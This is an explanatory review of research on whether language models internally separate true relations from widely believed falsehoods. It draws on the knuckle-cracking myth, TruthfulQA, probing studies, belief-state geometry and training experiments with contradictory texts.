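# Do Language Models Internally Separate True Relations from Widely Believed Falsehoods?

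## What is the difference between a true relation, a common false belief and an association?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. The people who produced that writing were often right and often wrong, and different groups made different mistakes. A model that predicts all of their writing well has to reproduce their mistakes along with their knowledge. Researchers want to know whether these models internally represent facts differently from popular errors.

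One common false belief is that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Kevin deWeber, a physician, compared people with and without hand arthritis. He found that 18% of those with it cracked their knuckles, compared with 23% of those without it, according to The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington state. An evidence summary for family doctors, *Does knuckle popping lead to arthritis?* (2016), also found no link, even after decades of the habit. DeWeber added that only a randomized study lasting decades could settle the matter, and that such a study is practically impossible. "False" here therefore means that the best available evidence is against the claim. In Popular Science's *Will cracking my knuckles give me arthritis?*, deWeber guessed that the myth survives because people who dislike the noise made up a story to stop it, which would mean the claim spread for reasons unrelated to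 joints.

A relation is a claim that links a subject to an object. Researchers often write it as a triple, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa), which is a true relation. *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) used triples of this form to test what models recall. The triple (knuckle cracking, causes, arthritis) has the same form and is false, but many people assert it, which makes it a common false belief. An association is a statistical tie between words or concepts that need not amount to a claim. For example, "Toronto" often appears near "Canada" in text because Toronto is the country's largest city, and it would do so even if nobody had ever mistaken it for the capital.

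Associations can produce false statements. When Kang and Choi gave the open model GPT-J the words "Bell Labs is owned by", it answered Google. The correct answer was Nokia, but Bell Labs appeared with Google in 5,167 training documents and with Nokia in only 1,744. People don't commonly believe that Google owns Bell Labs. In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the model preferred a word that appeared with the subject more often than the correct answer did. Associations also produce many correct answers. Picking the word that appeared most often with the subject recovered about 60% of the facts when Kang and Choi limited the choice to suitable answers for each relation.

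"Many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" is true even though cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis, because the sentence is a claim about people. A model needs such claims to answer questions about people. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) introduced a test of this distinction called KaBLE. A typical item states that Mary believes something and then asks whether Mary believes it. The right answer is yes, whether or not Mary is mistaken. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, gives results for 24 models. The newer group, dating from around May 2024 onward, reached 95% accuracy on false beliefs attributed to a third person but only 62.6% when the speaker used "I". Those models are now old, but the gap shows that they could separate a belief from a fact in one grammatical setting and often failed to in another.

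### The vocabulary of probing

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁). Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Suppose that seven in ten documents continue "Cracking your knuckles causes" with "arthritis" and the other three with "no harm". If the model has no other information, the best probability to assign to "arthritis" is 0.7, whether or not knuckle cracking causes arthritis.

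Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that even an accurate internal picture of the world would not yet be a belief if it came from next-token training. A belief is defective if it is false, but a state produced by this training is defective only if it predicts the text badly, which makes it a tool for prediction. They compare such states to animal tracks in snow, which carry information about the local wildlife although the snow has no knowledge of it.

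Their argument applies to a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next token. Given a question about knuckles, a base model may continue with an answer, or with a second question, as if completing a quiz sheet. Developers train a base model further to turn it into a chat assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict the ratings, then adjust the first model's weights to raise the predicted ratings. Hofweber and colleagues accept that a model trained in this way for truthfulness might have beliefs, but they note that raters reward what they themselves think is true. This is a serious weakness when the question involves a common false belief, because a rater who accepts the knuckle myth will mark it as correct.

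A language model computes each prediction in stages called layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. If the points for true statements tend to lie on one side of that space and the points for false statements on the other, the line from one side to the other is called a truth direction.

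A probe is a simple classifier that looks for such a pattern. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, trained probes on two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They fed in questions with answers already labelled correct or incorrect, recorded the final activations, and fitted a formula of this kind:

p(correct | h) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, fitting sets the list w and the number b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The score rises in the direction w. Researchers then test the probe on questions not used in the fitting.

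Researchers often report the outcome as an AUROC, sometimes shortened to AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. For example, if two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

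A good probe score shows that the information is present in the activations but, as Liu and colleagues point out, not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they change the activations or the weights and observe the output. For example, while a model is judging "The capital of Canada is Toronto", they might push its activations along the supposed truth direction and see whether its verdict flips from false to true. If the verdict doesn't change, the probe may have picked up a by-product that the model doesn't use.

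A language model could separate true relations from common false beliefs internally in several ways. It could represent them along different directions in its activation space or at different layers. True relations could be connected to more of the model's other knowledge, so that changing one also changes what follows from it. Or a false belief could become active only when the context involves the group that holds it, while true relations stay available in every context.

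### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) became the standard test of whether models repeat common false beliefs. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, and some people would answer each question wrongly because of a misconception. The researchers tried many of their initial questions on GPT-3, then OpenAI's large language model, and removed the ones it consistently got right. That left 437 questions, and they used what they had learned to write another 380. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis.

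Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, because the training text itself makes it likely. They contrast it with errors that come from a failure to learn, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 for 1241 × 123. The correct product is 152,643, and the wrong one is not a belief that people hold and write about. A model that predicts its training text better should stop making the arithmetic error but become more likely to give the knuckle answer.

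The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a single human participant who answered 250 questions with internet access. An answer only had to avoid asserting anything false, so "no comment" counted as truthful. The model's answers were both true and informative 21% of the time, and the participant's were 87% of the time.

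Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model sixty times smaller. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. To check whether some odd feature of the wording tripped up larger models, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question, turning it into ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better on those versions, as they do on most tests. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores. Both results favour imitation as the explanation, though subtler weaknesses could have played some part.

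The trend did not last. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), Evans, Chua and Lin reported that the strongest model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to the human baseline. The most capable models now tended to score highest, and scores seemed to rise with size even among base models. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that much of a chat model's ability to avoid popular errors comes from the training that follows pretraining.

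These scores are an imperfect measure of truth, because a model can gain points from style alone. The 2025 version of the test offers one correct and one incorrect answer to each question. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negative words. Without seeing the questions, the classifier picked out correct answers with 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715. Negation was the most important feature, which is partly to be expected, since the correct reply to a question about a myth is often that something does not happen.

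The same problem affects probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal representations. Namjoo and colleagues trained probes on several models' representations of the TruthfulQA answers, then tested them on new pairs in which the false answer had the hedged, negative style and the true one was a bare assertion. The probe for Llama-3.2-3B chose correctly only 26.7% of the time, far below chance. Training on a cleaned set of 476 pairs raised that to 45%, and most of the other probes improved too, generally by less. A probe that seems to detect truth on the original questions may therefore be relying in good part on negative wording, such as the word "not".

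TruthfulQA is also public, so its questions end up in training data, and *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) warns that high scores on such tests can reflect memorization. Models still make popular errors on other tests. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) tested people and versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini on 28 items about autism. The people erred on 36.2% and the chatbots on 44.8%. The study was small and covered a single topic, but it is a reason not to assume that models that do well on TruthfulQA handle misconceptions well in general.

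### What an answer leaves open

GPT-3's reply about arthritis could have several explanations. The training text may have contained little besides the myth, so the model had not learned the true relation. The model may have represented both the medical finding and the popular belief, and the wording of the question favoured the belief. Or it may only have associated "knuckles" with "arthritis" because the words often occurred together. The reply would be the same in every case, and Lin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that interpretability research could not yet systematically determine whether a model "knows" an answer that it fails to give.

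Different prompts changed how truthful GPT-3 was, but they did not significantly change its share of answers that were both true and informative. Most of the gain in truthfulness seems to have come from avoiding false statements without supplying true ones, so the gain does not prove that the model knew the correct answers.

Hofweber and colleagues propose a finer measure, which is to ask a model "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, and divide by the total for yes and no. If the yes answers total 0.6 and the no answers 0.2, the model's degree of belief in p is 0.75. But they concede that this captures only the belief a model reveals, and that it fails for a model that can answer contrary to its beliefs. The measure would fail in much the same way for a model that represented the truth but still gave the popular answer.

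Probes offer a second line of evidence, and they sometimes disagree with a model's outputs. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model's most likely answer to whether Sting is a police officer was yes, while a probe on its activations favoured no. Their wider results give only limited support to the view that a model encodes the right answer when it outputs the wrong one. On CREAK, a collection of true and false assertions, GPT-J's own answers were right 50.4% of the time and the probe's 71%, but a better prompt might have narrowed the gap. On general yes-or-no questions, the difference was under one percentage point. Most disagreements arose where the probe or the model had low confidence, and cases in which the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were common only on CREAK. The questions were also not chosen to set truth against popular opinion, so a successful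 probe may have learned to recognize what people commonly believe.

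## Why does predicting text call for tracking both facts and what groups believe?

Documents rarely come with a label giving the author's profession, religion or politics, yet all of these affect which words come next. A model that predicts text well therefore has to infer, from the words so far, what kind of writer or document it is reading. This unobserved kind is the source. The best prediction is an average over the possible sources, weighted by how likely each one is:

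P(next word | text) = Σₛ P(s | text) × P(next word | s, text)

The sum is over sources s. The first factor is the probability that the text comes from source s, and the second is the probability that such a source would write the word next. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but integrates over concepts instead of summing over sources.

Suppose experts write 30% of the texts about knuckle cracking, and 95% of their texts say it does no harm, compared with 20% of everyone else's. If nothing in a text indicates which group wrote it, the model should give "no harm" a probability of 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.425.

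Now suppose the text contains a cue that gives no information about joints but is nine times more likely in expert writing, such as a reference to a medical journal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, multiplies the odds of an expert source by nine, from 0.3 : 0.7 to 2.7 : 0.7. The expert share rises to 2.7/3.4, or 79%, and the probability of "no harm" rises to about 80%. A similar cue that is nine times more likely in non-expert writing would instead lower the probability of "no harm" to about 23%.

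Training rewards a model for using such cues. The penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If "harm" and "no harm" are the only options, a model that stays at 42.5% on texts with the expert cue has an average penalty of 1.15 bits, and a model that moves to 80% has one of 0.73. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, the average penalty reaches its minimum only when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies given all the preceding text. When the text comes from many sources, a model can match those frequencies only by using the evidence about which source it is reading.

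Truth plays no part in this calculation. The model only needs to know what each group writes and how to recognize the group.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a small example of this kind using an imaginary encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. One type believed a set of claims A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten claims each, with no author labels. By the fifth token of an article, a linear probe on the network's activations identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for A-type articles, it produced A-type claims 89% of the time. Nothing in the data made A or B true. Andreas concluded that there is no reason to expect that a model trained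 on authors with incompatible beliefs will, as a whole, hold a belief about any claim.

A model could also partly distinguish truth from falsehood by grouping writers by reliability. People who are right about joints are probably right more often about vaccines, so knowing that a writer is reliable helps predict what they will write. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models group writers with shared features into personas and use these to tell true statements from false ones. This approach fails on any question that the reliable writers get wrong.

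### How the truth could help prediction

A story might describe a mother who bakes cookies. Her children all say they want to eat the cookies in the kitchen, but their father has already eaten them. When the children go into the kitchen, they find none. A model that averaged the children's opinions would predict the wrong ending, because every child expected to find cookies. Similarly, if all of a team's supporters expect a win and the team loses 2–0, the match report still gives the score as 2–0. Events can differ from what everyone involved expects, so a model that tracks the state of the world can predict words that a model tracking only beliefs cannot.

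Language models make this distinction when the text states both the belief and the fact. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." With a few examples in the prompt, the base model Qwen2.5-14B gave the right colour 98% of the time for Anna's belief and 100% for reality.

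In these cases the narrator knows the facts and tells the reader, so the model only has to separate the narrator's view from the characters'. Separating those views doesn't help with knuckle cracking, where the narrator may be as mistaken as anyone else.

Measurements are better evidence, because their content depends more on the world than on the writer's opinion. The same is true of trial results, weather records and the error messages of computer programs. In deWeber's comparison, for example, knuckle cracking was less common among people with hand arthritis than among those without it. A model that had learned only the popular belief would predict the reverse, and training would penalize it for that. Corrections also help, since they usually state the false claim and then the true one. However, experts write most corrections, so a model could predict many of them just by tracking what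 experts say. Only measurements that surprise the experts themselves require a model to track the facts, and these are much rarer.

Storing the facts separately from what groups believe can also take less storage. Suppose 50 groups have opinions on 10,000 claims, and each group is wrong about 100 of them. Storing every group's opinions separately takes 500,000 entries. Storing the facts once and then listing each group's exceptions takes 10,000 + 5,000 = 15,000. Similarly, readers of a fantasy novel assume that water is still wet and fire still burns, so they only have to learn the few rules the author has changed.

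But a model saves space by storing what the groups share, which may be false. If 40 of the 50 groups accept the knuckle myth, storing the myth as the default with 10 exceptions takes less space than storing the truth with 40. The model would need some other reason to store the truth as the default. One possible reason is that true claims fit together, so a model can work out many of them from a few. Researchers have tested this by training models on texts that contradict each other.

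Some evidence suggests that models treat reality as the default and mark departures from it. When Steele and colleagues ended the cup prompt with only "The cup is", without asking about Anna or about the facts, the models gave the real colour in 75% to 100% of cases. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied other departures from reality, including paintings, hypothetical situations and the past. They found a small set of directions in activation space that controlled which colour a model gave for one kind of departure, then applied the same set to the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is full control, it scored between 0.71 and 0.89 in three small models. These models therefore seem to reuse one mechanism for many kinds of departure, as the economy argument predicts. But the prompts included which colour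 was real, and a model reading ordinary text about knuckles isn't told which claims are true.

### Why training may leave the truth unlearned

People sometimes say that predicting text forces a model to learn the truth. "Forces" is too strong, for several reasons.

If nobody has written down a correction of a false belief or a measurement that contradicts it, a model that represents the truth and a model that represents the error predict the training text equally well, so training doesn't favor the true one. The result of Riechers and colleagues doesn't change this, because it concerns word frequencies in the text, which also reflect people's mistakes.

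Evidence can also be too rare to matter. Suppose knowing the truth about some question reduces a model's prediction loss by 0.4 bits on one document in a million. The average reduction is then less than a millionth of a bit per document, and learning many other regularities would reduce the loss more for the same effort.

Finally, a model may be too small to separate beliefs from facts. Steele and colleagues tested whether models could work out what a character believes from what the character saw. For example, if Carol sees Anna paint a cup blue but does not see Ben paint it red, Carol should think it is blue. Three models with about 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) solved this task regardless of the order of events, while three with about 3 billion did not. The best of the smaller models was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on which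 painter came last. Different prompts shifted the size at which models succeeded, so size was not the whole explanation. Still, if a small model can fail to separate a belief from a fact when both are in the prompt, it could easily fail to do so for facts scattered across its training data.

### The geometry of uncertainty about sources

The mixture formula describes an ideal predictor, and real networks might do something cruder. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between states and emits a symbol with each move. An observer sees only the symbols.

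In one of their examples, a process emits 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. Suppose you start watching at an unknown point and see a 1. It is either the fixed 1 or a random 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, because the random digit is 1 only half the time. So the probability is 2/3 that the random digit comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. If you then see another 1, it must be the random digit, and you know exactly where you are in the cycle.

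Shai and colleagues call such a set of probabilities a belief state. "Belief" here means uncertainty about the process and need not involve any claim about the world. With three hidden states, the three probabilities add up to one, so each belief state is a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers trained a transformer on symbols from Mess3, fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional activations to the correct probabilities, and found the fractal in the fitted points. When they shuffled the pairing of probabilities and activations, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce fractals from just any data.

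In Mess3, however, the belief state is closely tied to the probabilities of the next symbol, which the network has to compute anyway. A second process gave a stricter test, because many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol and differ only in what comes later. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched distances between next-symbol probabilities (0.31). The network had kept information that would become useful only later in the sequence. The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all layers.

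Those processes each had a single source. Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026), in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, worked out what to expect when there are several. "Nonergodic" here means that one source produces the whole of each sequence, as one author might write a whole document. Their simplest case is a person who secretly picks one of two biased coins and then keeps flipping it. For more complicated sources, an ideal observer has to track both which source is active and what state that source is in. With two sources, the belief state has two blocks:

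belief = (w₁b₁, w₂b₂), with w₁ + w₂ = 1

Here w₁ is the probability that the first source is active, and b₁ is the list of probabilities for its hidden states if it is. As evidence for the first source builds up, its block grows and the other shrinks towards zero. In the knuckle example, the expert cue would scale the expert block to 0.79 and the other to 0.21.

To test this, Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on a mixture of two Mess3 processes with different settings. Both used the same three symbols, so no single symbol identified the source. A linear map recovered the predicted blocks with an R² of about 0.985, compared with about 0.45 for an untrained network. They note that other arrangements could hold the same information, such as one part for the source and separate, unscaled parts for the states. They also leave open what happens when sources overlap, which is an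 important gap because real groups agree about most things and differ on a few. The amount of data may matter as well. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) uses a simplified model of text on mixed topics to predict how the geometry depends on the number of training examples.

Natural language is much harder to test, because nobody knows its true hidden states. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, therefore had one language model write ordinary-looking text while a hidden variable with eight values shifted its activations. A new model with 110 million parameters then learned from the text alone. A probe on the new model's activations identified the variable's current value for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 12.5% for chance and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the writing process. A model trained on text without the hidden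 variable also beat chance, so part of the score reflects features that ordinary language already has.

Bigelow and colleagues had a larger model rate how happy, sad or frightening stories were after each sentence. Probes predicted these ratings from activations recorded when the model was given only the story. Pushing the activations in a chosen direction changed the ratings as expected.

These experiments make it plausible that language models track their sources in something like the way the formula requires. But they are not evidence that models track truth, because the hidden variables were sources, states and moods, which can't be true or false.

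### Four ways that truths and group beliefs could differ

If a model does learn both the facts and the errors, the arguments above suggest four places to look for a difference.

A model could represent truth and popularity along different directions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five independent hidden processes at once. Tracking every combination of states would have taken 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would have taken only 10. The networks used about 11, and gave each process its own nearly perpendicular set of directions. A model might separate truth and popularity in the same way if they varied independently, but they are strongly correlated because most of what people widely assert is true. When the researchers added noise that tied the processes together, tracking each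 one separately became less accurate, yet the networks still began with about 10 dimensions and used more only later in training, if at all. A model might likewise use one direction for both truth and popularity, even if this made its predictions less accurate.

A model could also handle facts and group beliefs in different layers, for example by retrieving the facts first and then adjusting them to the source. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, found a division of this general kind in a 48-layer model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They used stories in which an object moves while a character isn't looking, and swapped the outputs of individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Heads mostly in layers 29 to 35 registered whether the character's belief no longer matched the world, and heads in layers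 36 to 46 then retrieved the answer. Largely the same earlier heads responded to an out-of-date photograph and to a copied variable in computer code, so they seem to detect outdated records in general. However, this division is between choosing which version of the facts to use and retrieving it, and both steps apply to true and false beliefs alike.

True relations could have more connections to the rest of a model's knowledge. If knuckle cracking caused arthritis, people who crack their knuckles would have more of it, and hand surgeons would warn against the habit. Texts about arthritis rates and surgeons' advice don't fit the myth, so a model may store it as an isolated sentence. But some false beliefs belong to elaborate systems. Astrology has many rules that depend on each other, and a model has to learn those connections to predict what astrologers write.

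The last possibility, which follows from the mixture formula, is that group beliefs depend more on context than facts do. If every source gives a word the same probability p, the weights drop out and the prediction is p. If the sources disagree, the prediction changes with the weights. So a claim that everyone accepts should be available in every context, while a claim that one group accepts should depend on signs of that group. But this test separates agreed claims from disputed ones, so a universal error would look like a fact, and a truth known only to specialists would look like a group belief.

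| Possible difference | Observation that would count for it | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | A direction fitted to undisputed facts ranks unpopular truths above popular errors, and pushing activations along it changes the model's verdicts | The same direction groups popular errors with the truths |
| Layer | For equally common claims, changes at some layers alter what the model gives as fact, and changes at others alter only what it attributes to a group | Both respond to changes at the same layers |
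| Connections | Changing a true relation also changes answers about its consequences, while changing a popular error affects little else | Changes to elaborate false doctrines spread just as far |
| Context | The truth stays readable in the activations even in text by people who reject it, while the error appears only with signs of the group | Universal errors stay readable everywhere, and specialist truths only in specialist text |

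In an online forum discussion of this question, one participant conjectured that models may not store truths and shared lore, such as Catholic theology or the rules about vampires, in recognizably distinct ways. People write about vampires avoiding sunlight and about iron rusting, so a model needs both pieces of information to predict text. On this view, the difference would lie in the circuitry that detects whether the text is about vampires. The same participant allowed that facts that apply almost everywhere might be stored closer to the middle layers. But many truths are useful in only a few contexts, and those might be hard to distinguish from lore.

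The cup experiments give the conjecture some support. Steele and colleagues found that a small set of directions which controlled the colour Anna believed in also controlled the real colour, with 89% to 95% of its usual effect. Separate sets of directions, at the end of the question, selected between belief and reality, and copying the right set from another prompt switched the answer every time. However, in the one model where they tried it, a probe on a colour word's activations identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the belief or the reality sentence. This is not very surprising, because the words "believes" and "in reality" came just before the colours. The experiments also used only properties stated in the prompt, mostly colours and in one check materials, and a model may handle beliefs that it absorbed in training quite differently.

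## Does training favour the truth when the texts contradict each other?

Suppose a model's training text contains the same question twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, and nothing else distinguishes the two versions. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in the text would give each answer a probability of 50%. If the right answer gets more than that, training must favour truth, or at least some property that true answers tend to have.

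In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) ran this experiment with mathematics. Each set of training texts contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each solved once correctly and once with an error. For example, 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, and a slip in the last step might give 2x + 11. The models had 3.5 million to 86 million parameters and learned only from these texts.

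The training data for some models contained random errors, which differed from problem to problem, while the data for others contained coherent errors, which followed one false rule for each type of problem. One such rule was a(b + c) = ab + c, which turns the answer above into 2x + 5. Krestnikov expected the two kinds to have different effects because a model has to memorise random errors one at a time, while a false rule can be as short as the true one.

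### Why comparing two answers exaggerates the effect

Researchers usually test for such a preference by measuring pair accuracy, which is how often a model gives the right answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer. Random errors inflate this score. Suppose a problem can go wrong in ten equally likely ways, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct. It gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. Its pair accuracy is 100%, although it gives correct solutions the same total probability as incorrect ones.

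Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the program generating the errors could have produced, 12 per problem on average:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

A model that reproduces the training frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many wrong answers there are.

| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: share | Coherent errors: share | Coherent errors: share, equal lengths |
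|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

With random errors, the largest of these models had a pair accuracy of 87.4% but a share of only 59.0%. It did prefer correct answers, but only about a quarter as strongly as its pair accuracy suggested. The share was almost the same, 59.4%, with a second set of texts in which each problem appeared with either a correct solution or a wrong one.

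Small models spread some probability over answers that never appeared in training, so their low shares for the right answer don't mean that they favoured errors. When Krestnikov trained models on similar problems with no errors, the right answer had a share of 99.7% in the largest model but only 64.1% in the smallest.

### Errors that follow a rule

Coherent errors had no such disadvantage. The correct answer's share stayed a little below 50% at every size, mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter and models tend to give shorter texts more probability. Among answers of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote their own solutions, they solved 52.8% of new problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with coherent ones.

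Krestnikov found the same thing in ordinary prose, after altering a set of Wikipedia paragraphs by a fixed scheme that replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text favoured the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs. Each paragraph had only one false version, so pair accuracy was not inflated.

Another experiment varied how predictable the errors were. In some texts the wrong answer was random, and in others the last digit of a number in the problem determined it. In models with 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share of the probability was 54.9% with random errors and 43.4% with the learnable pattern. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters gave similar results. Yet these models did not prefer the false answers they had seen. When the only alternative was the wrong answer that fit the pattern,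 the correct answer still held 65.1% of the probability. Krestnikov's data cannot rule out that the models simply became less sure of their arithmetic.

The current version of the paper withdraws several claims made in the first. Krestnikov had argued that the preference for truth grows as the false alternative becomes more complicated. The main evidence was that pair accuracy jumped from 47% to 79% when the errors came from two false rules instead of one. But the true answer's share of the probability barely moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the jump came from dividing the false probability between two answers. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that coherent errors have an advantage over the truth and that the preference for truth appears at every model size. The paper now treats compression only as the motivation for the experiments, without evidence that it causes the effect.

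Training does sometimes work against a coherent error. It favoured the truth over one single-rule error, which added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct. The correct answer's share was 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model and 62.6% in the smallest. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. Perhaps the correct multiplications elsewhere in the solutions gave the true rule a majority.

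Checks may also help models favour the truth. When Krestnikov added steps that tied the false rules to other kinds of problems, the smallest model's pair accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9%, and the largest model's from 51.4% to 60.5%. This fits the argument that true claims have an advantage because they agree with each other. But Krestnikov did not measure the share in this experiment, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

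### Popular errors are also frequent

The knuckle myth resembles a coherent error because people who believe it all name arthritis, whereas people who get a historical date wrong name many different years. If Krestnikov's results carry over to ordinary text, training should partly filter out the wrong dates but not the myth.

A popular error may also be more common in the text than its correction. The 3.5-million-parameter model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Random errors had a much weaker effect, even when they were the majority. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer kept a share of 36.1% in the 86-million-parameter model, despite making up only 20% of the text. So a true answer can keep a larger share in the model than it has in the text if the wrong answers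 differ from each other.

Frequency matters in ordinary pretraining too. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appeared strongly predicted whether a model could recall it, in every language tested. The relationship is loose for individual facts. In *LMEnt* (2025), a model with a billion parameters learned some facts that appeared ten times or fewer and forgot some that appeared over a thousand times. Both studies counted true facts, but the training objective does not limit the benefit of repetition to true statements.

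A model can also get a fact wrong because the fact rarely appears in the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that a base model will make errors even if its training text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because there is no pattern it can use to work them out. A model could get a little-known medical finding wrong both because the finding is rare and because the text also contains a popular error that contradicts it.

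Krestnikov's models were far smaller than current chat models, and almost all the experiments used formal mathematics. The texts also contained no clues about who had written a solution or whether that writer was usually right. Real text contains many such clues, which might let a model separate truth from error even when both are coherent.

### How a truth direction can form

A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If so, recognising that one statement is false helps a model predict the next.

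Their evidence from real text is weak. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked 2.1% of events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But labels of this type record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as "false".

The main contribution is a very small transformer, with a single layer, that shows how a truth direction could arise. Each training text has four parts, such as "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality" and "British". In a proportion ρ of the texts, both answers are correct. In the rest, both are random. A model that can tell which kind of text it is reading saves, on average, this many bits when it predicts the second answer (assuming that there are many possible answers):

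H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is a full bit if half the texts are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The network first memorises the facts, so that "France's capital" leads it to predict "Paris". It then learns to compare its prediction with the answer in the text. In an idealised version, the subject "France" adds "Paris" to the network's activations and subtracts "France". The answer "Paris" does the reverse. If the text instead gives "Rome", that answer adds "Italy" and subtracts "Rome":

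- True text: (Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0
- False text: (Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome), where nothing cancels

Next, the network rescales its activations to a fixed length, a standard transformer step called normalisation. After a true statement, the activations contain little besides the prediction that Churchill was British, so rescaling amplifies it. After a false one, leftover terms take up much of the length, and the prediction becomes less confident. This difference also lets a linear probe separate true statements from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this simplified network, no linear probe could do so without the rescaling.

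They then trained every part of a one-layer network on 512 subjects, with 99% of the texts true. The network memorised the facts within 1,000 batches of text. For thousands of batches after that, it still predicted the correct second answer even when the first was false. A probe could separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. At about the same time, the network stopped predicting a correct answer after a false one. This change came later when 99.9% of the texts were true, and never came when all of them were.

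Transformers with up to nine layers went through the same phases on simple English sentences about things like where people worked. The researchers trained on one type of fact at a time, so they did not test whether a truth direction learned from workplaces would also work for another type, such as birthplaces.

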